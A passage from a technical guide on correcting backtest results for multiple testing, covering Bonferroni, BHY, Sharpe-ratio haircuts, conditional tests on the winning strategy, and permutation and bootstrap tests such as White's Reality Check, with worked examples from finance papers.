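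Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for most financial uses, but the formula in their paper leaves the largest p-value unadjusted, whereas the standard one multiplies it by $c(M)$. In their own example, the same strategies pass under either formula. But if five strategies all have p-values of 0.04, all five pass under their version, while the standard formula raises each p-value to 0.09.

### Turning a p-value back into a Sharpe ratio

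Investors think in Sharpe ratios, so Harvey and Liu convert the adjusted p-value back into one. They take a strategy with an annualised ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, chosen from 200 independent trials:

1. The t-statistic is $0.75\sqrt{20}$, or 3.35, and its p-value is 0.0008.
2. The chance that at least one of 200 worthless trials does this well is $1-(1-0.0008)^{200}$, or 0.15.
3. In a single test, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.44.
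4. Over 20 years, that t-statistic corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of $1.44/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.32.

The reduction, which they call a haircut, is 57%. They also apply the method to three well-known stock strategies: buying stocks with high earnings relative to price, momentum, and "betting against beta", which favours stocks that move less than the market.

| Strategy | t-statistic | Sharpe ratio | Reduced, 10 trials | Reduced, 50 trials | Reduced, 100 trials |
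|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings to price | 2.99 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 4.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Betting against beta | 7.29 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With 50 trials the first strategy loses half its ratio and the last only 8%. The reason is the shape of the normal distribution's tail. Far from zero, raising the t-statistic by a small amount $d$ divides the p-value by about $e^{td}$. Multiplying the p-value by $N$ therefore costs about $(\ln N)/t$ of the t-statistic, which as a share of the original is

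$$\frac{\ln N}{t^2}.$$

For 50 trials this gives 44% at a t-statistic of 2.99 and 7% at 7.29, close to the exact figures.

The formula uses the t-statistic, which depends on the length of the history as well as the Sharpe ratio. Betting against beta has about 87 years of data, and the formula cuts its ratio of 0.78 by 8%. With the 49.5 years available for momentum, it would cut the same ratio by 13%. Harvey and Liu conclude that the cut is at most 25% for ratios above 1.0, which fits a history of about 20 years. For a ratio of 1.0 over five years, picked from 100 independent trials, the cut is 96%.

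Harvey and Liu simulate the missing p-values when they apply Holm or BHY to a strategy and the other strategies tested are unknown. They draw these p-values from a model fitted to published stock-return factors, adjust the whole list, repeat this many times and take the strategy's median adjusted p-value. The result depends on how closely the unseen trials resemble published factors, and a private search may contain far more failures.

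The reduced ratio is the ratio that would be as significant in a single test as the observed ratio is after adjustment for multiple testing. It is not a forecast of future performance. For example, a strategy with an adjusted p-value of 1 gets a reduced ratio of zero even if its true ratio is probably positive.

### Why Bonferroni and the DSR disagreed

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, the best strategy from the language model's 102-trial search had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years, which gives a t-statistic of 3.78. Its one-sided p-value is 0.00008, or 0.008 after multiplying by the 102 trials. A two-sided test, which Harvey and Liu use, gives 0.016. The strategy passes either way, although its DSR under the 2014 formula was 0.86.

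At the 5% level, the one-sided Bonferroni test requires a Sharpe ratio of 1.47 and the 2014 DSR requires 1.95, so the winner, at 1.69, passes the first and fails the second. Almost all of the gap between the two thresholds comes from the strict denominator of the 2014 formula, which the previous section explained. The spread of the trials' scores adds little, since the DSR would still be only 0.89 if it used the sampling error of 0.45 in place of the observed 0.48. Repetition among the trials can't explain the gap either, because counting fewer trials would make the Bonferroni p-value even smaller. Bonferroni tests whether luck could plausibly produce a winner this good, while the DSR tests whether the winner's true ratio exceeds the hurdle of 1.21. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.8 should therefore pass Bonferroni and fail the DSR.

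The strategy's later Sharpe ratio of 0.18 doesn't show which rule is better. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.7 would do this badly or worse over four years about 15% of the time, and a ratio of 0.18 is only 1.6 times as likely from a worthless strategy as from one with a true ratio of 0.7.

To compare the rules, a researcher has to apply them to many searches in which the true skill is known. With 100 independent worthless trials, Bonferroni passes 4.9% of searches and the 2014 DSR passes 0.15%. If the winner has a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and five years of data, Bonferroni passes it 53% of the time and the DSR 21%. Bonferroni does better for anyone willing to accept a 5% error rate, provided that the trial count is accurate.

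### A t-statistic above 3

Often there is no honest count of how many tests were run. In a 2016 paper on the 316 or more factors that researchers had already tried, Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3 instead of the usual 2.

A hurdle of 3 is lenient for a field of that size. It corresponds to a p-value of 0.0027, which remains significant after a Bonferroni adjustment for 18 tests but not for 19. Harvey and Liu report the average monthly returns that a strategy with 10% annual volatility and 20 years of data needs to be significant. A single test requires 0.37%. After 300 tests, the requirement rises to 0.62% under BHY and 0.70% under Bonferroni, equivalent to t-statistics of 3.3 and 3.8.

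A t-statistic hurdle of 3 is also lenient for a large private search. The best of 100 independent worthless strategies has a t-statistic above 3 in 13% of searches, and the best of 1,000 does in 74%.

The main objection to a higher hurdle is that it rejects more real strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and eleven years of data clears a hurdle of 2 about half the time but a hurdle of 3 only 16% of the time. Quantpedia's *Are Currently Used Significance Levels for Investment Strategies Too Strict?* summarises a paper in which López de Prado and Lewis make this argument and derive a significance level that balances the risk of rejecting real strategies against the risk of accepting false ones. Harvey and Liu themselves moved in this direction in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, which replaces the universal hurdle with one calibrated to each data set,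 either for a chosen false discovery rate or for an acceptable ratio of misses to false discoveries.

Others doubt that false factors are common enough to need such a hurdle. In the model that Chen and Zimmermann fitted to published predictors, the true t-values have a standard deviation of about 3. A predictor with an observed t-statistic of 2.5 then has less than a 1% chance of a true value of zero or below, so rejecting it would usually be a mistake. But the model assumes that the true values are spread smoothly, with no group of predictors at exactly zero, and this assumption partly determines the result. The disagreement over the hurdle is largely about how many of the tested factors are real.

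### How many accepted strategies are false

Let $\pi$ be the share of tested strategies that are real, $\alpha$ the significance level and $1-\beta$ the power. Among the strategies that pass, the false share is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+(1-\beta)\pi}.$$

López de Prado and colleagues apply this to the hedge fund with 24 monthly returns from the section on non-normal returns. Their inputs are listed in skills.sh: 10% of such funds are skilled, the test is at the 5% level, and the power to detect a true monthly ratio of 0.5 is 0.589. Out of 1,000 funds, 100 are skilled, and 59 of those pass. Of the 900 worthless funds, 45 pass. So 45 of the 104 funds that pass, or 43%, are worthless.

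The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. A monthly ratio of 0.5 is 1.7 annualised, which is high even for a skilled fund. Halving the monthly ratio cuts the power to 0.31.

| Share of funds that are skilled | 5% level, true ratio 0.25 | 5% level, true ratio 0.5 | 0.5% level, true ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 58% |
| 5% | 76% | 62% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% | 11% |
| 20% | 39% | 25% | 5% |
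| 50% | 14% | 8% | 1% |

The stricter level in the last column cuts the false share sharply, but it also misses 64% of the skilled funds.

These figures are averages over all the funds that pass, and a fund that barely passes is more likely than average to be worthless. This fund's p-value is 0.034. The guide on skills.sh reports an "observed" false discovery rate of 36% for it, which is the share of worthless funds among those that do at least as well. On the same assumptions, a fund with a Sharpe ratio of exactly 0.456, like this one, has about a 73% chance of being worthless. That ratio is 3.3 times as likely for a skilled fund as for a worthless one, but worthless funds are nine times as common.

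A firm could estimate the share of real strategies from its own records by counting how many of its past ideas kept working with real money. The skills.sh guide recommends this and suggests 5% if no records exist. A share estimated from carefully chosen ideas will be too high for an automated search that tries everything. The guide also calculates the ratio a fund would need for a false share of 5%. For the hedge fund, with 5% of funds skilled and a true monthly ratio of 0.4, it prints a threshold of 0.76, but its own formula gives about 0.86, or 3.0 annualised. The fund fails to meet either threshold.

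The share of worthless strategies can also be estimated from a large set of p-values. Worthless strategies have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them are above 0.5. If 40 out of 100 strategies have p-values above 0.5, about 80 are presumably worthless. This works badly when the tests have low power. A skilled fund with an expected t-statistic of 1 has a p-value above 0.5 about a third of the time, so the method counts roughly 65% of such funds as worthless. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found an error of this size in simulations based on real funds, where the false discovery method misclassified 65% of funds whose returns differed by 2% from what their market risks would explain.

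### Testing the winner as a winner

A Bonferroni test of the best strategy has a more basic limitation, because its null hypothesis is that every candidate is worthless. If half of them are skilled, rejecting that hypothesis is correct even when the highest-scoring strategy is bad. Pav (2026; first circulated in 2019) tests the selected strategy itself in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*.

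The method, which Lee and colleagues developed for choosing variables in regressions, treats the winner's victory as given. If the trials are independent, the winner's t-statistic $t_1$ must be above the runner-up's, so under the null hypothesis it follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up cut off. The p-value is the part of this truncated distribution that lies above $t_1$:

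$$p = \frac{1-\Phi(t_1)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = \max_{j>1}\frac{t_j-\rho_j t_1}{1-\rho_j},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between trial $j$ and the winner. For independent trials $c$ is just the runner-up's t-statistic.

For the 102-trial winner, whose t-statistic is 3.78, an independent runner-up with a t-statistic of 2.5 would give a p-value of 0.013, and one at 3.5 would give 0.34. The strategy passes only if the runner-up's Sharpe ratio was below about 1.32, but the published results don't include that ratio. A runner-up that is nearly a copy of the winner can raise the p-value less than an independent one. With a runner-up at 3.70, the p-value is 0.73 if the two are independent but 0.005 if their correlation is 0.95, because such a close copy would be expected to score almost as well as the winner.

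Pav checked the conditional test's error rate in 100,000 simulated searches, each with 100 strategies, five years of daily returns and correlations of 0.7. The p-values were almost exactly uniform, as they should be. Fat-tailed returns made little difference, but Pav warns against using the test when strategies far outnumber the days of data. In a separate simulation with 20 worthless strategies, ordinary Bonferroni almost never rejected when correlations were high, while the conditional test's rejection rate stayed close to 5%.

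The power simulations used 100 independent strategies and four years of data, and included Hansen's adjustment, which leaves clearly poor trials out of the count. When one strategy was good and the other 99 were bad, the conditional test had the highest power, because Bonferroni still corrected for all or most of the bad strategies. Hansen's adjustment recovered a modest part of the power lost to that correction. When all the strategies were equally good, the conditional test had the lowest power. Even with a true annualised ratio of 3.4 for every strategy, it detected skill only about half the time, because the winner was usually just ahead of the runner-up.

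Pav gives an extreme example of this with real data. Over 99 years, healthcare had the highest monthly Sharpe ratio of five US industry portfolios, at 0.193, just ahead of consumer stocks at 0.192. The lower 95% limit for healthcare's true ratio is 0.145 without correction and 0.125 with Bonferroni. With the conditional test it is −0.056, so a true ratio of zero can't be ruled out, even though healthcare's t-statistic is 6.6 and the weakest industry's is 5.0.

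In return, the conditional test protects against choosing a bad strategy from a group of good and bad ones. Pav simulated 105 strategies with true annualised ratios spread between −1.1 and 1.1. The winner's true ratio was zero or negative in fewer than 10% of searches. When the winner's true ratio was zero, the conditional test accepted it about 5% of the time, and the other tests accepted it much more often.

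Since bad winners are rare in such a mixture, the methods produced similar shares of false discoveries overall. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.5% reduced that share more than switching tests did, and Pav concludes that the level probably matters more than the choice of test. This favours Bonferroni at a strict level for most searches, since it is simpler and still works when the top two strategies are close.

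The revision also withdrew some claims about a version of Bonferroni that corrects for correlation. That version subtracts part of the average score, so very bad strategies can make it reject too often even when no strategy has skill. Pav credits the language model Claude Opus 5.5 with finding the flaw.

Truncation works even less well for estimating the winner's true ratio. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) found that estimates based on the truncated distribution became extreme whenever the top two scores were close. The James–Stein estimator, which is closely related to the shrinkage formula in the section on selection bias, performed best overall. It was nearly unbiased when true ratios were normally distributed, but overstated the winner's ratio when half the strategies were equally good and half equally bad.

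The choice among the tests depends on what the researcher has recorded and which mistake would be costly:

| Method | Inputs | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Winner's p-value, number of trials | Chance of any false discovery |
| Holm | Every trial's p-value | Chance of any false discovery |
| BHY | Every trial's p-value | Expected share of false discoveries |
| t-statistic above 3 | Winner's t-statistic | No fixed rate, since the error grows with the search |
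| DSR, 2014 formula | Winner's returns, number of independent trials, spread of Sharpe ratios | Chance of accepting a strategy chosen in advance whose true ratio is no higher than the hurdle |
| DSR, 2026 formula | Winner's returns, number of independent trials, spread of Sharpe ratios | Roughly, the chance that a search without skill passes |
| Prior-based false share | Significance level, power, share of strategies that are real | Expected share of false discoveries, if the assumed share and power are right |
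| Conditional test | Every trial's t-statistic and its correlation with the winner | Chance of accepting the winner when the winner itself is worthless |

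## Permutation and bootstrap tests

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) and Bonferroni's adjustment use a trial count to calculate how well the best of many worthless trials should do. A researcher who still has the search code can instead measure the effect of luck directly, by rerunning the whole search hundreds of times, each time shuffling the data to destroy any real pattern. If the best result from shuffled data is often as good as the best result from the real data, the real result is weak evidence of skill.

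### Shuffling the whole search

A permutation test of a search has five steps:

1. Fix the whole pipeline, including the features, the settings to try, the way of splitting the history and the rule for choosing the winner. Run it on the real data and record the winner's score.
2. Shuffle the data to break the relation under test, for example by pairing each day's features with the return from another day.
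3. Rerun everything on the shuffled data, including the training and the choice of winner, and keep only the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled searches.
5. Count the shuffled searches whose best score is at least as good as the real one. If there are $b$ of them, then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

If 30 of 999 shuffled searches match or beat the real winner, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031. The 1 added to both counts represents the real data, which are one of the 1,000 arrangements. Without it, a test in which no shuffle reached the real score would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

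The best trial may differ from one shuffled search to the next. This is appropriate because the test compares the best result from the real search with the best result from each shuffled search. All the trials in a shuffled search must use the same shuffled data, so that nearly identical trials still produce nearly identical results. The researcher then doesn't have to estimate an effective number of trials.

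A common shortcut keeps the winning rule and shuffles only its positions. This compares the winner with random trading and ignores the search. Suppose the shortcut gives a p-value of 0.001 and the rule was the best of 100 independent ones. The chance that at least one of 100 worthless rules would do this well is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} = 0.095,$$

so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

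Some permutation tests repeat only part of the search, so they do not correct for luck in the steps they leave out. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) examines whether copying certain groups of cryptocurrency traders would have been profitable. One of its controls relabels the traders and ranks the groups again, keeping the groups' sizes and overlaps the same. According to the paper, randomizing the labels does not rerun the discovery of the groups.

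### Sixteen million rules

Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026), in *The Logic of Factor Portfolios*, repeated a very large search in full on shuffled returns. They recorded whether each US stock was above or below the median on twelve well-known signals, such as momentum and value, and tested every possible rule that combines up to four of these yes-or-no answers. One such rule holds any stock that looks favourable on value, momentum or recent reversal. In each of 10,000 rounds, they shuffled the next month's returns among the stocks within every month from 1973 to 2004 and searched all the rules again.

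| Signals in the rule | Rules tested | Best t-statistic, real data | Level that 5% of shuffled searches exceed | p-value | Average t-statistic of the top 100, 2005–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.25 | 2.85 | 0.016 | 0.17 (all 12) |
| 2 | 330 | 5.04 | 3.74 | 0.0002 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 23,980 | 7.94 | 4.57 | 0.0001 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 15,987,015 | 8.64 | 5.56 | 0.0001 | 1.41 |

A t-statistic of 5 would be overwhelming evidence if only one rule had been tested, but one often arises by chance in a search through sixteen million rules. None of the 10,000 shuffled searches produced a t-statistic as high as 8.64. About 1.9 million independent rules would give the same level of 5.56 as the shuffles, which shows how much the sixteen million rules overlap.

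### What to shuffle

The null hypothesis of a permutation test depends on what is shuffled, so two tests of the same strategy can give conflicting results if they shuffle different things.

| Shuffle | What stays the same | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, before training | The features | The features contain no information about the labels |
| Positions across dates | The market's returns and the average position | The timing of the positions is unrelated to returns |
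| Market returns across dates, with prices rebuilt from them | The set of returns | The order of past returns contains nothing the pipeline can use |
| Asset names within each date | The dates, the market's moves and the sizes of the trades | The choice of assets on each date is unrelated to their returns |

Shuffling the order of a strategy's own returns cannot test its performance, because the mean, standard deviation and Sharpe ratio stay the same. Testing timing requires the positions as well as the returns, so researchers should save both in the trial record.

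*Unanimously Bullish* uses random draws to test the exits of a trading system. The system sells a stock when DeepSeek, one of the language models it consults, recommends selling. Of the 53 exits with a known outcome, 58.5% were followed by a fall in the stock over roughly the next month, compared with 51.4% for random stocks on the same dates. The test kept the dates of all the exits, replaced each stock with a random one, and repeated this 5,000 times. In 16% of the repetitions, the random stocks did at least as well as the real exits. Because the dates stay the same, a general market decline raises both percentages and can't make the exits look skilful.

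A p-value of 0.16 from so few exits doesn't show that the system has no skill at timing them. The real exits came before 31 falls, compared with an expected 27, and about 34 would have been significant at the 5% level. The draws also included stocks the system didn't own and so couldn't have sold. Drawing only from stocks it held would test the exit decision more directly.

The same study tests the system's purchases by keeping their dates, amounts and selling times and changing only the stocks. When it replaces the stock in each purchase with a separate random draw, the p-value for the return above the market is 0.001. When it replaces each real stock with the same random stock in every purchase, the p-value is 0.010. The second figure is more believable because the real system bought the same stocks repeatedly and earned most of its profit from two of them. Separate draws spread the money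 over more stocks, which makes extreme results rarer than in an equally concentrated portfolio. For the 22 purchases made after the rules took their current form, the p-value is 0.28. None of these p-values is corrected for the author having tried at least eight versions of the system.

Shuffling can also show how a model makes its predictions. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) proposes two tests for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. One shuffles the category labels to check whether the classifier has found any real connection between features and categories. The other keeps the labels and shuffles each feature separately among cases in the same category. This removes the relations between features within a category but leaves each feature as informative on its own as before.

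Suppose a model uses momentum and volatility to predict which stocks will rise. If it does just as well after the researcher shuffles the momentum values among the stocks that rose and, separately, among those that fell, it gains nothing from the way the two features combine. A simpler model that adds up their separate effects might do as well. Such a model fails the feature test but can still pass the label test.

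For trading rules, David Aronson's *Evidence-Based Technical Analysis* (2006) popularised a permutation test that the statistician Timothy Masters had developed. The test keeps every rule's sequence of positions, shuffles the market's daily changes in the same way for all the rules, and records the best average return. This is fast because the rules need no retraining. Aronson tested 6,402 rules on the S&P 500 and found none significant after allowing for the search. For systems that learn from data, Masters shuffles the price changes, builds a new price history from them and repeats the training. He shuffles changes instead of prices because shuffling prices would create unrealistically large daily jumps.

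### When the real order is special

A permutation test is valid if the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The real score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) includes a proof of this result, which requires neither normal distributions nor a large sample.

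Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but daily market data usually aren't. Overlapping labels cause some of the largest errors. Suppose a researcher measures the correlation between a signal and the return over the next 20 days, using a new observation every day, so that consecutive labels overlap. If the signal also changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.95 from one day to the next, a lucky match between the two lasts for weeks. Shuffling individual days breaks up these runs of luck, so the shuffled scores vary too little. The variance of the real score is larger by the factor

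$$1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{19} 0.95^h\left(1-\frac{h}{20}\right) = 14.6,$$

so its standard error is 3.8 times as large as the shuffles suggest. About a third of worthless signals would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Ordinary autocorrelation causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If daily returns have a correlation of 0.05 and the positions one of 0.95, the standard error is only about 5% too small.

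Volatility clustering can make a permutation test pass too many worthless rules when those rules trade more in turbulent markets. Suppose one day in five is three times as volatile as the rest, and a worthless rule trades only on those days. Shuffling its positions moves most of its trades to calm days, where profits and losses are smaller. If the score is total profit, about 19% of such rules would pass a 5% test. Using the Sharpe ratio instead removes most of this error, because dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for the larger moves.

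Market drift can make a mostly long strategy look skilful. The US stock market's Sharpe ratio of 0.61 would give a t-statistic of 2.7 if it lasted 20 years. A test against random choices between buying and selling short would then give a p-value of 0.003 for owning the market. Shuffling the strategy's positions across dates avoids this problem, because the shuffled strategy is long as often as the real one.

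Drift can also hide skill in a search. If one candidate always owns the market, shuffling the dates leaves its average return unchanged, so the best shuffled score is never lower than the market's. A rule that has good timing but invests on only half of the days may then fail the test. To correct for this, Aronson subtracts the market's average daily change from every day's change before scoring the rules.

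Wang and colleagues shuffle stocks within each month, which avoids most problems with time, but their null hypothesis is that the signals are completely independent of the next month's returns. One of the twelve signals is volatility, and volatile stocks tend to have larger gains and losses even if their average return is no different. The null hypothesis is therefore probably false whether or not any rule makes money. Wang and colleagues point out that rejecting it shows that returns depend on the signals in some way, not necessarily that the average return is higher. The gap between 5.56 and 8.64 is probably too large to be explained by differences in volatility alone, since a t-statistic already divides by the standard deviation.

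### Blocks, shifts and sign flips

Researchers can reduce these errors by shuffling in a way that keeps more of the data's structure.

| Method | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single days | The set of values | All order in time |
| Shuffle blocks of days | Patterns much shorter than a block | Patterns that cross the joins, and slow cycles |
| Circular shift | Each series' own order, except at one join | The alignment of positions with returns |
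| Random sign flips | The size and date of every gain or loss | Its direction, including any drift |

A block shuffle cuts the history into blocks of consecutive days and rearranges them. For the signal with overlapping 20-day labels, blocks of 60 days would reduce the share of worthless signals that pass the test from a third to about 6%. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence between nearby days but leave fewer blocks to rearrange. Five years of daily data contain only 21 blocks of 60 days.

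An example from astronomy shows why shuffling single days is not enough. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) tests whether brief points of light on old photographic plates were more common around the dates of nuclear tests. It shuffles the test-date labels over 2,718 observation days, then repeats the analysis with blocks of 30, 60 and 90 days. If the nuclear tests and the lights both came in clusters for unrelated reasons, a few overlapping clusters could produce a strong association. Shuffling single days breaks up the clusters, which makes such an overlap look rarer than it is.

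A circular shift moves the whole series of positions forward by some number of days and wraps the end round to the beginning. Very short shifts are unsuitable because they preserve part of the real relation. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) links actions that companies take to changes in later quarters, and scores the link on a scale where 0.5 means no predictive ability. The score is 0.658 on the unshifted data, 0.629 when the actions are shifted by two quarters, and between 0.480 and 0.507 for shifts of five to eight quarters. The main test therefore uses only shifts of at least five quarters.

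Circular shifts also offer few clearly different arrangements. A five-year history has 1,259 possible shifts, but if a strategy typically holds positions for 60 days, neighbouring shifts give almost the same result and only about 20 are clearly different. A p-value far below 0.05 would therefore be hard to trust.

Sign flips work well for comparing a strategy with a benchmark over the same days. The researcher takes the daily differences in return and gives each one a random sign, using the same signs for all the trials. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, uses this method for most of its paired measurements. The test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a gain and a loss of the same size are equally likely. The insurance fund described earlier violates this assumption because it usually gains 1% and occasionally loses 9%.

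None of these methods can restore exchangeability if the market changed during the backtest period. If both volatility and the strategy's positions were much larger in the first half than in the second, even a circular shift pairs large positions with calm markets.

### White's Reality Check

A bootstrap test resamples the trials' returns instead of breaking the link between forecasts and outcomes. It needs only the matrix of returns in the trial record, so a reviewer can run it without the code or the positions. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) introduced this approach to test the best of many models.

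Let $\bar f_k$ be the average amount by which trial $k$ beat a benchmark over $n$ days. The null hypothesis is that no trial has a true average above zero. The statistic is the best result,

$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k.$$

The researcher then draws $n$ dates with replacement, uses the same dates for every trial, and computes each trial's average $\bar f^*_k$ over them. The best result in this resample is

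$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar f^*_k - \bar f_k).$$

The p-value comes from comparing $V$ with the values of $V^*$ from many resamples. White suggests 500 or 1,000.

Subtracting $\bar f_k$, called recentring, imposes the null hypothesis. Suppose trial A beat the benchmark by 0.06% a day and trial B trailed it by 0.02%. In one resample, A averages 0.09% and B averages 0.03%. Recentring changes these to 0.03% for A and 0.05% for B. The higher of the two, 0.05%, is below the 0.06% that A, the winner, averaged in the real data, so this resample doesn't add to the winner's p-value. Without recentring, the resampled averages would centre on the observed averages, which include any luck the winner had.

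White uses the stationary bootstrap of Politis and Romano, which draws blocks of random length to preserve autocorrelation. It starts on a random date. For each following day, it jumps to a new random date with probability $q$ and otherwise takes the next date in the history, returning to the beginning if it reaches the end. The blocks average $1/q$ days, or ten days when $q$ is 0.1. Blocks of fixed length would always join at the same places in the resampled series. Random lengths avoid this and make the series stationary, meaning that every day in it has the same statistical properties.

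White's example forecasts the daily return of the S&P 500 from June 1991 to May 1994. The candidates are all 3,654 linear models that use three of 29 technical indicators. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a forecast based on the average past return. Its p-value is 0.0036 when it is tested as if it had been the only model, but 0.204 under the Reality Check, which accounts for all the candidates.

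A Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value of 0.0036 by 3,654 and cap the result at 1. The Reality Check is less severe because many of the models share indicators and make similar forecasts. Its p-value of 0.204 is about what correcting 0.0036 for 63 independent tests would give.

The calculation is also easy to update as a search grows. After each new model, the researcher needs to keep only the best real score and the best recentred score in each resample so far, not the returns of every earlier model. Two teams can extend each other's searches without revealing their models if they use the same resampled dates. In White's example, the p-value drops whenever a new best model appears and rises slowly in between.

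Like the probability of backtest overfitting, the Reality Check does not retrain the models, so it can't remove the benefit of fitting a model to the same returns used in the test. White's own forecasts avoid this problem because they use coefficients estimated only from earlier data. The theory also assumes a large sample and a market whose statistical properties don't change. Like the formulas for the Sharpe ratio's error, a bootstrap can't account for a crash that isn't in the historical data.

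### Poor candidates and further winners

The Reality Check treats every trial as if its true average were zero, even trials that are plainly much worse. Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent worthless rules on five years of data. The best rule needs an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 1.47 to pass at the 5% level. If the researcher adds 900 independent rules whose trading costs leave them no chance of winning, recentring removes their losses and the test counts them as serious candidates. The required ratio then rises to 1.74.

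Very volatile candidates also reduce the test's power if it compares average returns. One rule with ten times the volatility of the others would produce the largest recentred average in most resamples, so an ordinary rule would need a t-statistic of about 16 to pass.

Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, fixes both problems. It divides each trial's average by its standard error, so that volatile trials no longer dominate. It also recentres to zero only the trials whose t-statistics are at least

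$$-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}.$$

For 1,260 days this limit is −1.98. Trials below it keep their poor averages in the resamples, so they almost never produce the best score. In the example, the 900 hopeless rules would have t-statistics far below the limit, and the required Sharpe ratio would return to about 1.47. The correction has little effect when the poor trials are only slightly bad, which is one reason it recovered only a modest part of the lost power in Pav's simulations.

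Both tests check only whether at least one trial beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise method, also from 2005, identifies further trials that do. It works like Holm's adjustment but uses the bootstrap to set its thresholds, so it accounts for correlation between trials.

Suppose 20 independent rules are scored by their t-statistics. The 5% hurdle for the best of 20 is 2.80. If ten rules exceed it, the method accepts them, removes them and calculates a new hurdle of 2.57 for the remaining ten. Two more rules, with t-statistics of 2.70 and 2.60, now pass. The hurdle for the last eight is 2.49, and if none of them reaches it, the method stops with twelve accepted rules. In large samples, the chance that the method makes any false discovery is at most 5%, even though some of the 20 rules are real.

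The full-search permutation test of Wang and colleagues doesn't offer this guarantee for individual rules. It controls the chance of a false discovery only when no rule has a premium. If the best rule does have a premium, a second rule above the same threshold counts as a discovery only under further assumptions.

### Ninety years of trading rules

Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-snooping, technical trading rule performance, and the bootstrap*, applied the Reality Check to rules that chart traders use. Earlier researchers had reported that a few simple rules, such as moving averages, predicted the Dow Jones Industrial Average, but those rules might have become well known only because they happened to fit the past. Sullivan, Timmermann and White therefore assembled 7,846 rules of the same general types and tested the best one, correcting for the search over all of them.

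From 1897 to 1986, the best rule beat the benchmark by more than searching across many rules could explain. Its superior performance did not continue over the next ten years. This is consistent with the Reality Check's result, because the test assesses whether a rule's average advantage over a given period was real, and 90 years of data give it a lot of power. It doesn't test whether the advantage still existed at the end of that period, or whether anyone could have earned the profit. For most of those years, investors had no cheap way to trade the whole index at its closing price.

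The 7,846 rules also only approximate the real search. Traders had discarded many other rules over the century, and those still familiar in the 1990s were more likely to have worked. Leaving out the discarded rules makes the p-value too small.

### Precision, cost and hidden errors

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 19 shuffles the minimum is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.001. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* uses 400 shuffles for each null hypothesis, and no shuffled score reaches the real one, so every p-value equals the minimum of 0.0025. Readers therefore can't tell from the p-values which result is strongest. A researcher applying Bonferroni to 100 separate permutation tests needs at least 1,999 shuffles in each for a p-value to be able to reach 0.0005. Near 0.05, a p-value from 999 shuffles has a standard error of 0.007, so 0.045 and 0.055 are hardly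 different.

Computing time depends mostly on whether the models need retraining. Without retraining, testing 1,000 trials over 1,260 days with 1,000 resamples takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. White had tested 3,654 models by 1999. Pav writes that the Reality Check and its variants do not scale to hundreds or thousands of assets, which is too pessimistic for ordinary return matrices. A permutation test with retraining is much slower. If a search trains 100 models and each takes one minute, 999 shuffled searches take 69 days on one computer, although many computers can share the work. Repeating a search done by a language model takes even more computation.

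Permutation and bootstrap tests leave out trials that nobody recorded. The p-value of 0.0001 for the search through sixteen million rules accounts for all the combinations of the twelve signals, but not for the earlier searches that made those signals well known.

Whether a permutation test catches leakage depends on whether the researcher shuffles the data before or after calculating the features. The rule in the earlier example trades at the morning price using an average that includes the day's close. If the researcher shuffles the returns, rebuilds the prices and recalculates the average, the shuffled searches contain the leak too, so their scores will also be excellent and the real result won't stand out. If the researcher calculates the features first and shuffles only the labels, the leak improves only the real score, and the result looks highly significant. The Reality Check can't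 detect the leak either, because it takes the inflated returns as given.

A small p-value doesn't measure how large an advantage is or how long it will last. The best three-signal rule that Wang and colleagues found had a t-statistic of 7.94 over 32 years, or an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.40. Over the next 20 years, the top 100 three-signal rules had an average t-statistic of 1.02, or a Sharpe ratio of about 0.23. Selection explains only part of this fall. When Wang and colleagues divided the original period into halves in many different ways, the rule with up to three signals that did best in one half typically had a Sharpe ratio about 40% lower in the other. The later loss was more than 80%, so probably either the returns themselves had declined or earlier researchers' choice of signals had inflated the original returns.

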